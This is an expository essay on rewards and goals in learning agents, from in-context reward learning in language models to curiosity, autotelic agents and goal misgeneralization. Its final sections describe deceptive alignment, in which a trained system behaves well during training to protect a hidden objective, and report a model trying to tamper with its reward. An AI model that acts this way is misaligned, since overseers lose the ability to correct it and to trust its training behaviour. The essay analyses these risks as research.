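A trained language model can receive rewards as numbers written in its input next to its earlier attempts. If its answers improve, researchers often call this *in-context reinforcement learning*, because the parameters stay fixed. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models learn from reward in this way. In each round, they show the model the task and its earlier attempts with their rewards. They alternately ask for a completely different answer and for one that will earn a higher reward, then score the new attempt and add it to the input.

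One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model, GPT-4.1, supplied the rewards itself by estimating whether each step could still lead to 24. Within 50 attempts, it solved 90% of 100 problems, compared with 49% when the researchers picked the best of many independent attempts and 47% when it revised its answers using its own written criticism.

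The method also did well on other tasks:

- In creative writing, an automated judge preferred its passages to those of the strongest rival method in 59% of comparisons.
- In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, its best scores averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for self-criticism.
- On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model Qwen3-32B solved 47%, compared with 23% unaided and 43% with self-criticism. In the model's reasoning mode, self-criticism did slightly better, with 83% against 80%.

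Performance fell in tests where Song and colleagues removed the reward. In one test, they set every reward to zero, which marks every attempt as a failure. In another, they removed the reward and also asked only for different answers. Both changes do more than hide which attempts were good, so the drop in performance does not isolate the effect of reward.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that labelled the best attempts as the worst. A learner that pursued reward should do badly with flipped rewards. But with flipped rewards, Qwen-3.5-9B still did much better on two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld than it did with independent attempts. Random rewards, or none, worked about as well as true ones.

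In this experiment, the earlier attempts in the input could come to differ between conditions, so Kwon and colleagues also ran a version that kept them the same. They gave six models 60 programming problems each, with the same five earlier attempts in every condition. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 213 showed no improvement over independent attempts. In another 133, true rewards helped, but no more than flipped or random ones. Only 14 pairs (3.9%) did best with true rewards. The test was strict, since a tie counted against the true rewards, but it gives little sign that the models were using the rewards to improve.

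The models mostly copied earlier attempts. Including ten stored attempts in the input, without rewards, raised the share of Qwen-3.5-9B's programs that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. Adding the true rewards made the model copy the best attempt slightly more often and the worst slightly less often, and flipping a reward reversed the effect, so the model did respond to the rewards. But the largest effect of a reward on the probability of copying an attempt was about 14% as large as the effect of including the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its copy rate from 3% to over 13%.

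| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 | Six, including Qwen-3-4B, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini; Qwen-3.5-9B in most tests |
| Tasks | Game of 24, creative writing, ScienceWorld, competition mathematics, abstracts of unseen papers | Two sets of programming problems, ScienceWorld |
| Instructions | Alternately "completely different" answers and higher rewards | Programming: write code, given earlier attempts and their test results. ScienceWorld: imitate high-scoring episodes |
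| Attempts in the input | As many as fit | At most ten in programming |
| Changes to the reward | All zero, or absent | Flipped, random or absent |

Even on ScienceWorld, which both studies used, the conditions differed. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and wrote a reward after each action, which shows the model which step earned it. Kwon and colleagues used smaller models and gave each episode a single total. They found that flipping the rewards did more harm when the rewards were words, from "failure" to "success", than when they were numbers, so the way a reward is written also matters. They did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters.

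A programming problem already states what the program should do. A model can pursue that goal without any reward, and it would be right to ignore a label that marks a working program as a failure. The results of Kwon and colleagues show that improvement over many attempts doesn't establish that a model has taken the reward as its goal. They don't show what a model would do if the reward were its only indication of what to do.

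One of Song and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that case. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles, using papers published after the model's training data ended. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version recovered. It reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.46 for the better of two methods based on self-criticism. The model can't work out an abstract's exact wording from the title alone, so the reward may well have guided it. But the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts could account for part of the gain. Flipping the rewards in this task would be a better test than flipping them in programming.

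Internal measurements show that models process the numbers. Song and colleagues labelled attempts at random with rewards of 1 or 10 and examined 2,048 attention heads, the components that control how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. In 29% of them, attention varied with the label, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) gave models eight scored examples and found that an example's output probability tended to rise more when its score was higher. On reading and mathematics tasks, the rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, and they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores.

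These findings are compatible with those of Kwon and colleagues, because a correlation can be strong even if the changes in probability are small. Kaneko and Baldwin also listed the examples from lowest to highest score, so the best example came last, where Qwen-3.5-9B was most likely to copy it. Position may therefore explain part of the correlation.

Kaneko and Baldwin prove that attention with suitable weights can combine examples in proportion to their scores, much as a standard reinforcement learning update does. They don't claim that trained models use those exact weights. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Laskin and colleagues in which networks trained to learn from rewards in their input improved even on bandit problems whose best arms were the opposite of those in training.

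To steer an ordinary language model by scores, it may be better to let a program act on the scores, for instance by selecting which attempts the model sees. Kwon and colleagues got better results when they showed the model only its highest-scoring attempts than only its lowest-scoring ones. Telling the model what to do was less effective. When they asked it to try a meaningfully different direction from the attempts in its input, it kept copying them at almost the same rate, about 30%.

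### From a spoken purpose to a concrete goal

An instruction in words may also need to be translated into something the system can act on. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) analyses this translation for open-ended learning robots, which explore and practise skills without an assigned task. Such robots may spend much of their time on skills their users don't need. The framework is meant to direct their learning while leaving them free to decide how to learn.

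A person has a *purpose* that applies in any setting, such as sorting fruit into containers. The robot has its own internal versions of such purposes, called *desires*. Some are *needs* that the designer built in, such as keeping the battery charged, and others are *missions* that the robot learns from people. In a particular kitchen, purposes and desires both become concrete *goals*, such as apples in the pot and pears on the plate. The person and the robot are aligned if their goals correspond to the same states of the world.

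Each step can go wrong separately. The *alignment problem* is to ensure that the robot's desire matches the person's purpose. A customer who says "throw away the bad fruit" may mean only rotten fruit, while the robot's desire is to throw away bruised fruit too. The *grounding problem* is to find the right concrete goal for a desire in a particular place. A robot with the right desire might still throw away sound russet pears because their brown skin looks rotten on camera. The customer could correct the first mistake by explaining what she means, but to correct the second, the robot has to learn what rotten pears look like.

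Baldassarre and colleagues describe two ways for a robot to learn a mission. A person can communicate the mission through a shared medium such as language, which is quick but ambiguous. The robot can also infer the mission from examples of results the person likes, but this takes more of the person's time, and what the robot infers from a few examples may not generalise. The person could combine the two methods by saying "clear the worktop" and then approving or rejecting a few results.

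The robot must also weigh its desires against one another. The framework gives each desire a priority and a utility, which measures how good a situation is for that desire alone. The robot multiplies each desire's utility by its priority and adds up the results. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot with a mission to visit a person during the day, at priority 10, and a need to recharge, at priority 2. It keeps visiting until its battery is nearly flat, so the user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives visits at night a negative utility. If a visit has a utility of 1 and recharging a nearly empty battery has a utility of 4, a daytime visit scored 10 against 8 for recharging before the change, and scores 5 against 8 after it.

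The framework also distinguishes a purpose that one good result satisfies from one that requires skill at a whole class of results. If the customer wants the fruit put away, one suitable arrangement is enough. If she wants the robot to learn to handle fruit so that she can choose a job later, it should learn to produce as many arrangements as possible. The formal version covers only goals of reaching a state, so it leaves out standing instructions such as keeping the worktop clear all evening.

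Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of this idea in simulation. A robot arm stood on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The researchers gave it one of two spoken purposes, to learn to manipulate blue objects or green ones. The system then worked as follows:

1. Speech recognition turned the purpose into text, and a vision program listed the objects on the table.
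2. A language model picked the objects that were relevant to the purpose.
3. The arm started its practice near one of them.
4. While exploring, it earned three equally weighted rewards: one for experiences whose outcomes its internal models disagreed about, one for coming within 15 cm of the relevant object, and one for lifting that object by at least 5 cm.

Afterwards, Cartoni and colleagues tested the arm on 24 goals, each given as an image. Six were postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight involved pushing one, and eight involved picking one up and placing it in a box. They compared their system with LEXA, which it was built on, and with their own version of ALAN, a system that seeks out changes in its surroundings. LEXA had nine training runs, and each of the other conditions had three.

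The directed robots did better than LEXA and ALAN at reaching, pushing and placing the cube that matched their purpose. They also learned to put it in a box, which the other two systems had not begun to learn. All the systems did about equally well on postures, but the directed robots did worse with the other cube. This suggests that the purpose focused their learning, since a generally better learner would have done better with both cubes.

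Each condition had three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The directed robots were also rewarded for approaching and lifting an object, and LEXA was not, so the comparison does not show how much the spoken purpose contributed by itself. The words "blue" and "green" determined which cube the arm practised with, but the programmers had already chosen what it would be rewarded for doing with that cube.

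## Can a learner set its own goals?

Some learners receive no goal from a user. They compute their own rewards, or invent targets and practise reaching them. A kitchen robot of this kind might spend its first night in a new home opening drawers and stacking bowls. Whether the robot set those goals itself depends partly on where its rewards came from.

### The optimal reward problem

A reward usually does two jobs. The designer judges the agent by it, and the agent learns from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate these jobs. The designer judges an agent's whole lifetime by a *fitness function* F, which might count the meals it ate. The agent learns from a reward function r, which can be different. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the r that makes a given agent do best by the fitness measure:

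$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

A(r) is agent A learning from the reward r, E is an environment drawn from the distribution P, and h is the history of the agent's lifetime in E.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, and each meal satisfied it for one step. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty again about ten steps after a drink. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. These were the best values:

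| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step while it is thirsty. A drink saves it about 0.4 over ten steps, and eating when it isn't thirsty gains it 0.51. If the penalty for thirst were ten times as large, a drink would be worth about eight meals, and the agent would do better to stay by the water. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone included a penalty for thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Drinking contributes to fitness only as a means to eating, but the best reward function made it rewarding in itself.

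The reward captured what was the same in every environment, that water helps. The agent still had to learn where the water was.

In another experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing anything else (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agents therefore spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which might have looked like play to someone who watched only that half, and were ready when the food appeared.

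### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

If the designer wants the agent to eat, it seems odd that a reward for eating isn't best. In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues give an example in which it is disastrous. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it without going there. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

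$$r=\beta_F\,e+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where e is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird plans as if it could see everything that matters. When rewarded only for eating, it predicts worms where it has eaten before and gets stuck. The best reward gives it 0.98 for an action it hasn't taken for 100 steps, 0.49 for one it took two steps ago, and only 0.147 extra for eating, so the bird keeps moving from one corridor to the next. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the bird's faulty model, the best policy for eating was to stay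 stuck.

The reward only partly makes up for the faulty model. In a longer test of the same task, Sorg and colleagues found that the bird with the best reward ate 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that tracked which corridors it had checked ate 0.115.

Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the bird could plan. The bird could now see the worm, which might be up to eight steps away. A bird that looks three steps ahead finds no food in any of its plans when the worm is six steps away, so it chooses at random. A reward for neglected actions makes some plans better than others. The reward helped birds with intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan or one that could look eight steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that an agent without limits would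 do best with the designer's own goal as its reward.

People may be in the same position as the bird. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by aiming directly at having them. Anyone with less understanding, they argue, gains an evolutionary advantage by valuing food and sex as ends in themselves.

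### Learning a reward from many lifetimes

Trying every reward function is slow even when each consists of four numbers. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced this search with gradual adjustment of the reward during the agent's life. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the approach to a reward computed by a recurrent neural network with parameters η. At every step, the network takes in the agent's history, including the rewards that define the task, and outputs an intrinsic reward, which is the only reward the agent learns from. The outer loop adjusts η to raise the *lifetime return*, the return in task reward over all the episodes of the agent's life.

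Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a task, and give a new agent a random policy with parameters θ.
2. Let the agent act, and update θ to increase its intrinsic reward.
3. After several updates, calculate how a small change in η would have changed θ, and how that would have changed the lifetime return.
4. Adjust η in the direction that raises the lifetime return, and let the agent continue.

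Step 3 is possible because the agent's update is a differentiable function of the rewards. Suppose raising the reward for opening a cupboard by 0.01 would make the kitchen robot open cupboards 1% more often, which would lead to 0.3 more dinners over its lifetime. The outer loop would then raise the reward. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues trace the effects of a reward change through only a few of them and use another network to estimate the return from the rest of the agent's life.

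They tested the method in small grid worlds and examined what the rewards had come to encode:

- **A hidden goal.** The goal stayed in one place throughout a lifetime. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured returning to it.
- **Three objects.** Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The reward led agents to try A and C, go back to the better one, and avoid B, which can never be better than C.
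- **A key and boxes.** The key was worth nothing in itself but opened boxes. Agents that learned from the task reward never learned to open one, while the learned reward led agents to fetch the key.
- **A regular change.** The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the intrinsic reward for the currently better object turned negative, which made the agent's choices more varied and helped it adapt.

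The intrinsic reward can make an agent seek object A in one life and object C in another, although nobody labels either as the goal. The task reward still determines which object is worth seeking.

The learned rewards also helped agents that, unlike those in training, had reversed controls, could move diagonally, or used a different learning algorithm. Meta-learners trained by RL² and MAML did badly when the controls were reversed, because they had learned how to act with the original ones. With the original controls, the RL² network did better than agents that learned from the intrinsic reward, because it didn't have to start from a random policy.

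*How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method for periods without task reward. The agent alternates between practice, in which it follows a learned reward, and matches, in which it is scored on the task. In the simplest example, an agent carries rubbish from the left end of a corridor to a bin at the right end. At first, the best reward for practice was higher towards the right. After 200 matches, when the agent could reliably deliver one load, the reward was highest at the left end for an agent without rubbish, so it practised going back for more. A kitchen robot could practise at night in this way, changing its exercises as it improved, but its practice reward would still be learned from how well it cooked the next day's dinners.

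### Learning rules found by machine

In these systems, people still choose the algorithm by which an agent learns from its rewards. In DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do that job too. The network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets towards which the agent adjusts its policy and predictions. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. Many agents use the same network in different environments, and the outer loop adjusts the network to improve the agents' performance.

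An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had also described a system that learned both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Oh and colleagues worked on a larger scale, training one rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments. They tested both on games that neither rule had been trained on, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. Some of the predictions came to signal large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

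The DiscoRL rule specifies how to train an agent, but it doesn't supply a task. Each environment still provides the rewards, and people chose the environments and the measure of performance for the outer loop. Someone who wanted to train a kitchen robot with DiscoRL would still need a reward for cooking.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to remove some of this human input by training a rule on random neural networks that act as environments, instead of on games designed by people. However, the sixteen training environments were selected from those generated, and the outer loop still needed a measure of success. It is unclear whether longer training would make the rule competitive.

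### Curiosity, learning progress and empowerment

Designers can also write an intrinsic reward by hand. The simplest version of curiosity rewards an agent for *prediction error*:

$$r_t=\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here ŝ is the next state the agent predicted and s is the one that occurred. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards based on prediction. A robot with this reward opens unfamiliar cupboards because it predicts their contents badly, and stops once it can predict them well.

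However, some things stay unpredictable. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A robot that knew all the cupboards would get the most reward by tossing a coin forever. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*, because a screen of random static has the same effect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent then learned the way to the goal more slowly.

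*Learning progress* avoids this problem by rewarding a fall in prediction error:

$$r_t=\bar e_{t-\tau}-\bar e_t$$

Here ē is the average recent error on an activity, and τ is the time between the two measurements. The robot gets no reward on average for the coin, because the error stays at 0.25. It gets 0.15 for a cupboard if the error falls from 0.20 to 0.05. But the robot has to repeat an activity many times to measure its progress, and it may give up on anything that is hard at first. If its first hundred attempts to crack an egg fail in the same way, its measured progress is zero, as with the coin.

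*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n};S_{t+n}\mid s_t=s)$$

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's next n actions and the state that follows, taken over all ways of choosing the actions. In a fully predictable world, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach 16 states has 4 bits of empowerment, and one in a corner that can reach only 4 states has 2 bits. Static doesn't add to empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect it.

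An agent that seeks empowerment tends to keep its options open instead of using them. A raw egg can be fried, boiled or poached, but a fried egg can't be boiled, so frying it may lower the agent's empowerment. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the options matter. A dial with 100 positions offers 6.6 bits of empowerment even if it isn't connected to anything.

No fixed reward formula suits every learner. In the hidden-goal task of Zheng and colleagues, a bonus for rarely visited places and a curiosity reward both helped agents explore, but also made them keep exploring after they had found the goal. Sorg and colleagues studied an agent whose sensors could not distinguish two squares in a dark room, so it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. A reward for prediction error might have kept it in the room. The best reward instead penalised the agent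 for being where its model was inaccurate, with a weight of −0.963, and the agent learned to go round the room. It ate 0.090 worms per step, compared with 0.014 when eating was its only reward.

### Information as the only final goal

Most designers use curiosity to improve a system's performance on a task. Laurent Orseau removed the task in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He argued that an agent that depends on rewards needs a teacher to define them, so it isn't fully autonomous. His knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher because its only final goal is to find out which world it is in.

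The agent begins with a probability w(ν) for each possible environment ν. In a later version by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), which allows for chance in the environment, the value of a history h is the information it has provided:

$$G(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h)}{w(\nu)}$$

If a jar is equally likely to hold salt or sugar, tasting the contents provides 1 bit of information. If a coin is equally likely to land heads 90% or 10% of the time, one toss provides about 0.53 bits about which kind of coin it is. Tossing a coin already known to be fair provides none, even though the outcome is unpredictable, so the agent avoids the noisy television problem. Orseau's original version rewarded improbable histories, which works in a world without chance but would reward an agent for tossing a fair coin.

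Information may also be a safer target than reward for an agent that can tamper with its own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device that lets an agent choose what it observes. An agent that seeks reward would use the device to show itself the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks knowledge would gain little from the device, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it chose itself.

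The ideal agent considers every computable environment, so nobody can build it exactly, but a small example illustrates its autonomy. In a kitchen with 20 closed cupboards, each equally likely to be full or empty, it would choose which to open and in what order without being told. Once it had gained all 20 bits of information, it would have no reason to prefer cooking to standing still. Orseau is right that the agent needs no teacher while it runs, but he chose information as its final goal, and its initial probabilities determine which experiments are informative. If the designer had made it certain that the cupboards were empty, it would expect to learn nothing by opening them.

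### Agents that invent their own targets

A curious robot gets a reward for whatever is new to it. An *autotelic* agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", instead sets itself a target, such as getting the pan into the sink, and practises until it can reach it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) reviewed this work in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. A typical agent works as follows:

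1. Generate possible goals, for example by sampling from a range of object positions or from results it has already seen.
2. Select one, often by learning progress.
3. Act on it with a policy that takes the goal as an input.
4. Check whether the result meets the goal, and compute a reward.
5. Update the policy. A failed attempt can also serve as a successful example of reaching whatever result it did produce.

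Suppose the robot's success rate has recently risen from 30% to 60% at lifting lids and from 98% to 99% at opening drawers, and has stayed at 0% for cracking eggs. If it selects goals in proportion to its progress, it will practise with lids 30 times as often as with drawers, and never with eggs. Once it can lift lids reliably, it will move on to other tasks without a new instruction.

The designers usually fix how the agent represents goals, how it selects them, how it checks success, and how it learns from the result. The representation limits which goals the agent can set. If a goal consists of a pan's coordinates, the agent can aim for any position of the pan but never for a clean pan. Goals expressed in words are less restricted. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), Colas and colleagues trained an agent with a simulated partner that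 described what the agent had done. The agent then recombined words from these descriptions into new goals. An agent that had heard "open the red drawer" and "close the blue box" could set itself the goal of opening the blue box. The researchers wrote the rules for recombining words, and the agent learned to recognise success from the partner's descriptions.

An agent might also learn its goal representation from a reward. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, write the reward for action a in context c as

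$$r(c,a)=-\lVert h(c)-f(a)\rVert^2+e_c(c)+e_a(a),$$

where h(c) is a goal suggested by the context and f(a) is the outcome of the action. The other two terms depend only on the context or only on the action. Suppose a robot gets its highest score for 5 grams of salt when Ann is eating and for 3 grams when Ben is, and adding 4 grams scores −1 with either of them. From enough scores, it could work out that the goal is 5 grams for Ann and 3 for Ben, though nobody had stated either amount.

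Rolf and Asada prove that any reward or value function can take this form. They also describe a simulated learner that developed the goal of reaching for objects from a general reward for visually striking things. But on their account, goals only describe desires that lower-level rewards or values have already determined. The learner discovers "5 grams for Ann" by itself, but only because the scores already reflect Ann's taste.

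### Language models that propose the goals

A language model can suggest goals that an engineer did not think to include. In Voyager (2023), a system that plays the building and survival game Minecraft, GPT-4 proposes the next task based on the player's possessions and surroundings. It also writes the code for the task and checks whether the task succeeded. The developers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible.

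Researchers also train models on problems that the models set for themselves. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, trained language models on programming puzzles that the models had written and solved, using a program to check the solutions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have a single model write short programming puzzles and then try to solve them, while a program runs the code and checks the answers. The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing them. If it solves a share p of its attempts at a puzzle, the reward for having proposed it is

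$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1\\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1.\end{cases}$$

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model, a proposer that sets questions and a solver that answers them. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the system treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct. The main part of the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that gave that answer.

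Absolute Zero's formula favours the hardest puzzles that the model can sometimes solve, while R-Zero's favours questions on which half of the solver's attempts succeed. When an eighth of the attempts succeed, the proposer receives 0.875 in Absolute Zero and 0.25 in R-Zero. When half succeed, it receives 0.5 and 1 respectively. Researchers still decided what makes a question worth asking, even though the models write questions that no researcher has seen. The models also learned what a question looks like from the text on which they were first trained, most of it written by people.

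An engineer could also let a robot rewrite the rule it uses to select its goals, but the robot would then need a test of whether the new rule was better. The test might be how fast it learns, or how many dinners it cooks. If the engineer let the robot revise that test, it would need another standard for judging the revision, unless it accepted changes at random. The robot therefore has to start from a standard that a programmer wrote or that an outer process, such as meta-training, selected. It might still come up with a goal its maker never thought of, such as balancing a ladle on the rim of a pan. The robot would have generated the goal's content itself, but with a rule that came from outside, whether or not that makes the goal any less its own.

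## Does a trained learner pursue the goal it was trained on?

Training scores what a system does, so it does not distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. For example, one kitchen robot might pursue finished dishes while another pursues the ringing of the oven timer. If steam and the smell of food also appeared exactly when a dish was done and the timer rang, a robot could earn full rewards by pursuing any one of these four things or any combination of them, which makes 15 possible goals.

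*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or do nothing useful, and its training rewards are compatible with all three.

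Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways a goal can go wrong. In *goal misspecification*, the stated goal allows interpretations that people did not intend, as with the chess program rewarded for taking pieces. In *goal misgeneralization*, the system behaves as intended throughout training and testing, but it has learned a goal that later leads it to behave in unintended ways. The timer robot is a case of misgeneralization, since its maker correctly rewarded finished dishes.

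### Trained systems that search

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimized to do from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. The designer of a bottle cap searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares sequences of moves is an optimizer, but a network that labels X-ray images usually isn't.

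Training is also an optimizer, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If it produces a network that does its own searching, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write the training objective, called the *base objective*. The network's internal objective, called the *mesa-objective*, is whatever happened to produce good results in training. The *inner alignment* problem is making these two objectives match, and the *outer alignment* problem is making the base objective match what the programmers intend.

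A mesa-objective, unlike an acquired goal, requires a system that searches internally. A robot with a thousand well-tuned habits and no such search can still have an acquired goal. Finding a mesa-objective would require looking inside the system.

A toy model suggests when training will produce search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on habits tuned to each of N kinds of task, or on building a network that performs x bits of search for itself, which costs f(x). If every kind of task needs a completely different policy, the optimization available for each one is

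$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose P is 100 and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With one kitchen, it is best to use all of P for habits, which supply 100 bits. With 50 kitchens, habits supply only 2 bits per kitchen, while search supplies 10 in each. Search is better once there are more than 10 kitchens. The model rests on several questionable assumptions, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it implies that the variety of tasks that makes a learner general also favours learned search. A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect because it favours habits prepared in advance.

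An advanced mesa-optimizer might work out what the base objective is. Hubinger and colleagues describe three possible results:

- Training builds the base objective into the mesa-objective.
- The mesa-objective comes to refer to the base objective, as if the robot pursued "whatever my training rewards".
- The system keeps a different objective and satisfies the base objective only as a means, because poor performance would lead training to change its parameters.

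Hubinger and colleagues call the third result *deceptive alignment*. It requires a system that can model its own training, acts to protect its objective from change, and expects the pressure of training to end eventually. Such a system would behave well throughout training, so good behaviour there would not be evidence against deceptive alignment. They presented this as a theoretical possibility for systems more advanced than those of 2019. They added that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, since networks are difficult to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

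### Reward as a shaping force

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the assumption that a clever reinforcement learner will come to want reward itself. He starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, a basic method of the kind he discusses, the change to the network's parameters θ after an action is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

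Here α is the step size and G is the return that followed action a in state s. The return determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that action in similar situations. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward. If the robot took a dish out of the oven because the crust looked brown, a high return strengthens its response to brown crusts.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's computations are about rubbish, so the updates triggered by the button strengthen those computations. The AI may later understand that the button causes the updates, but pressing it would not advance anything the AI has learned to pursue.

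He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. An agent can exploit a badly written reward without being a reward optimizer. For example, a robot that earns 1 per dish might serve single peas on fifty plates but have no interest in the counter that records its score. A reward optimizer would prefer to change the counter.

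One objection to Turner is that training selects systems for high reward, and should therefore select those that want reward. He replies that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek the goal or red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

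Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with a reward-maximizing policy. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in practice, because they require thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If a robot never pressed the reward button in training, its training never reinforced pressing it.

Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that a system able to take control of its reward mechanism and stay in operation would maximize its reward by doing so. This is compatible with Turner's argument about which behaviour training strengthens, because the proof only covers which behaviour would earn the most reward. Bengio and colleagues also report that a leading AI developer has seen one model try to tamper with its reward, but this doesn't show whether the model wanted the reward for its own sake.

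Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that reward shapes a system without fixing its goal, and both use evolution as an example. But Hubinger and colleagues describe a trained system that searches for ways to meet one objective (a mesa-optimizer), whereas Turner describes one with many learned responses that become active in particular situations. Hubinger and colleagues still treat the base objective as a standard that the system's own objective should match. Turner denies that reward specifies a goal at all. He advises designers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize and to consider which computations each reward will strengthen.

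His denial goes too far, because if a purpose meets the conditions Bowling and colleagues identified, a designer can write a reward that ranks policies exactly as she wants, and that reward can still act as reinforcement during training. But potential-based shaping supports his practical advice. It changes when the learner receives reward, so two rewards that express the same purpose could build different habits.

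Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. He also said he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. The text used to pretrain such a model already discusses rewards, so the model could start with computations about reward, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

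### Cheese in the corner

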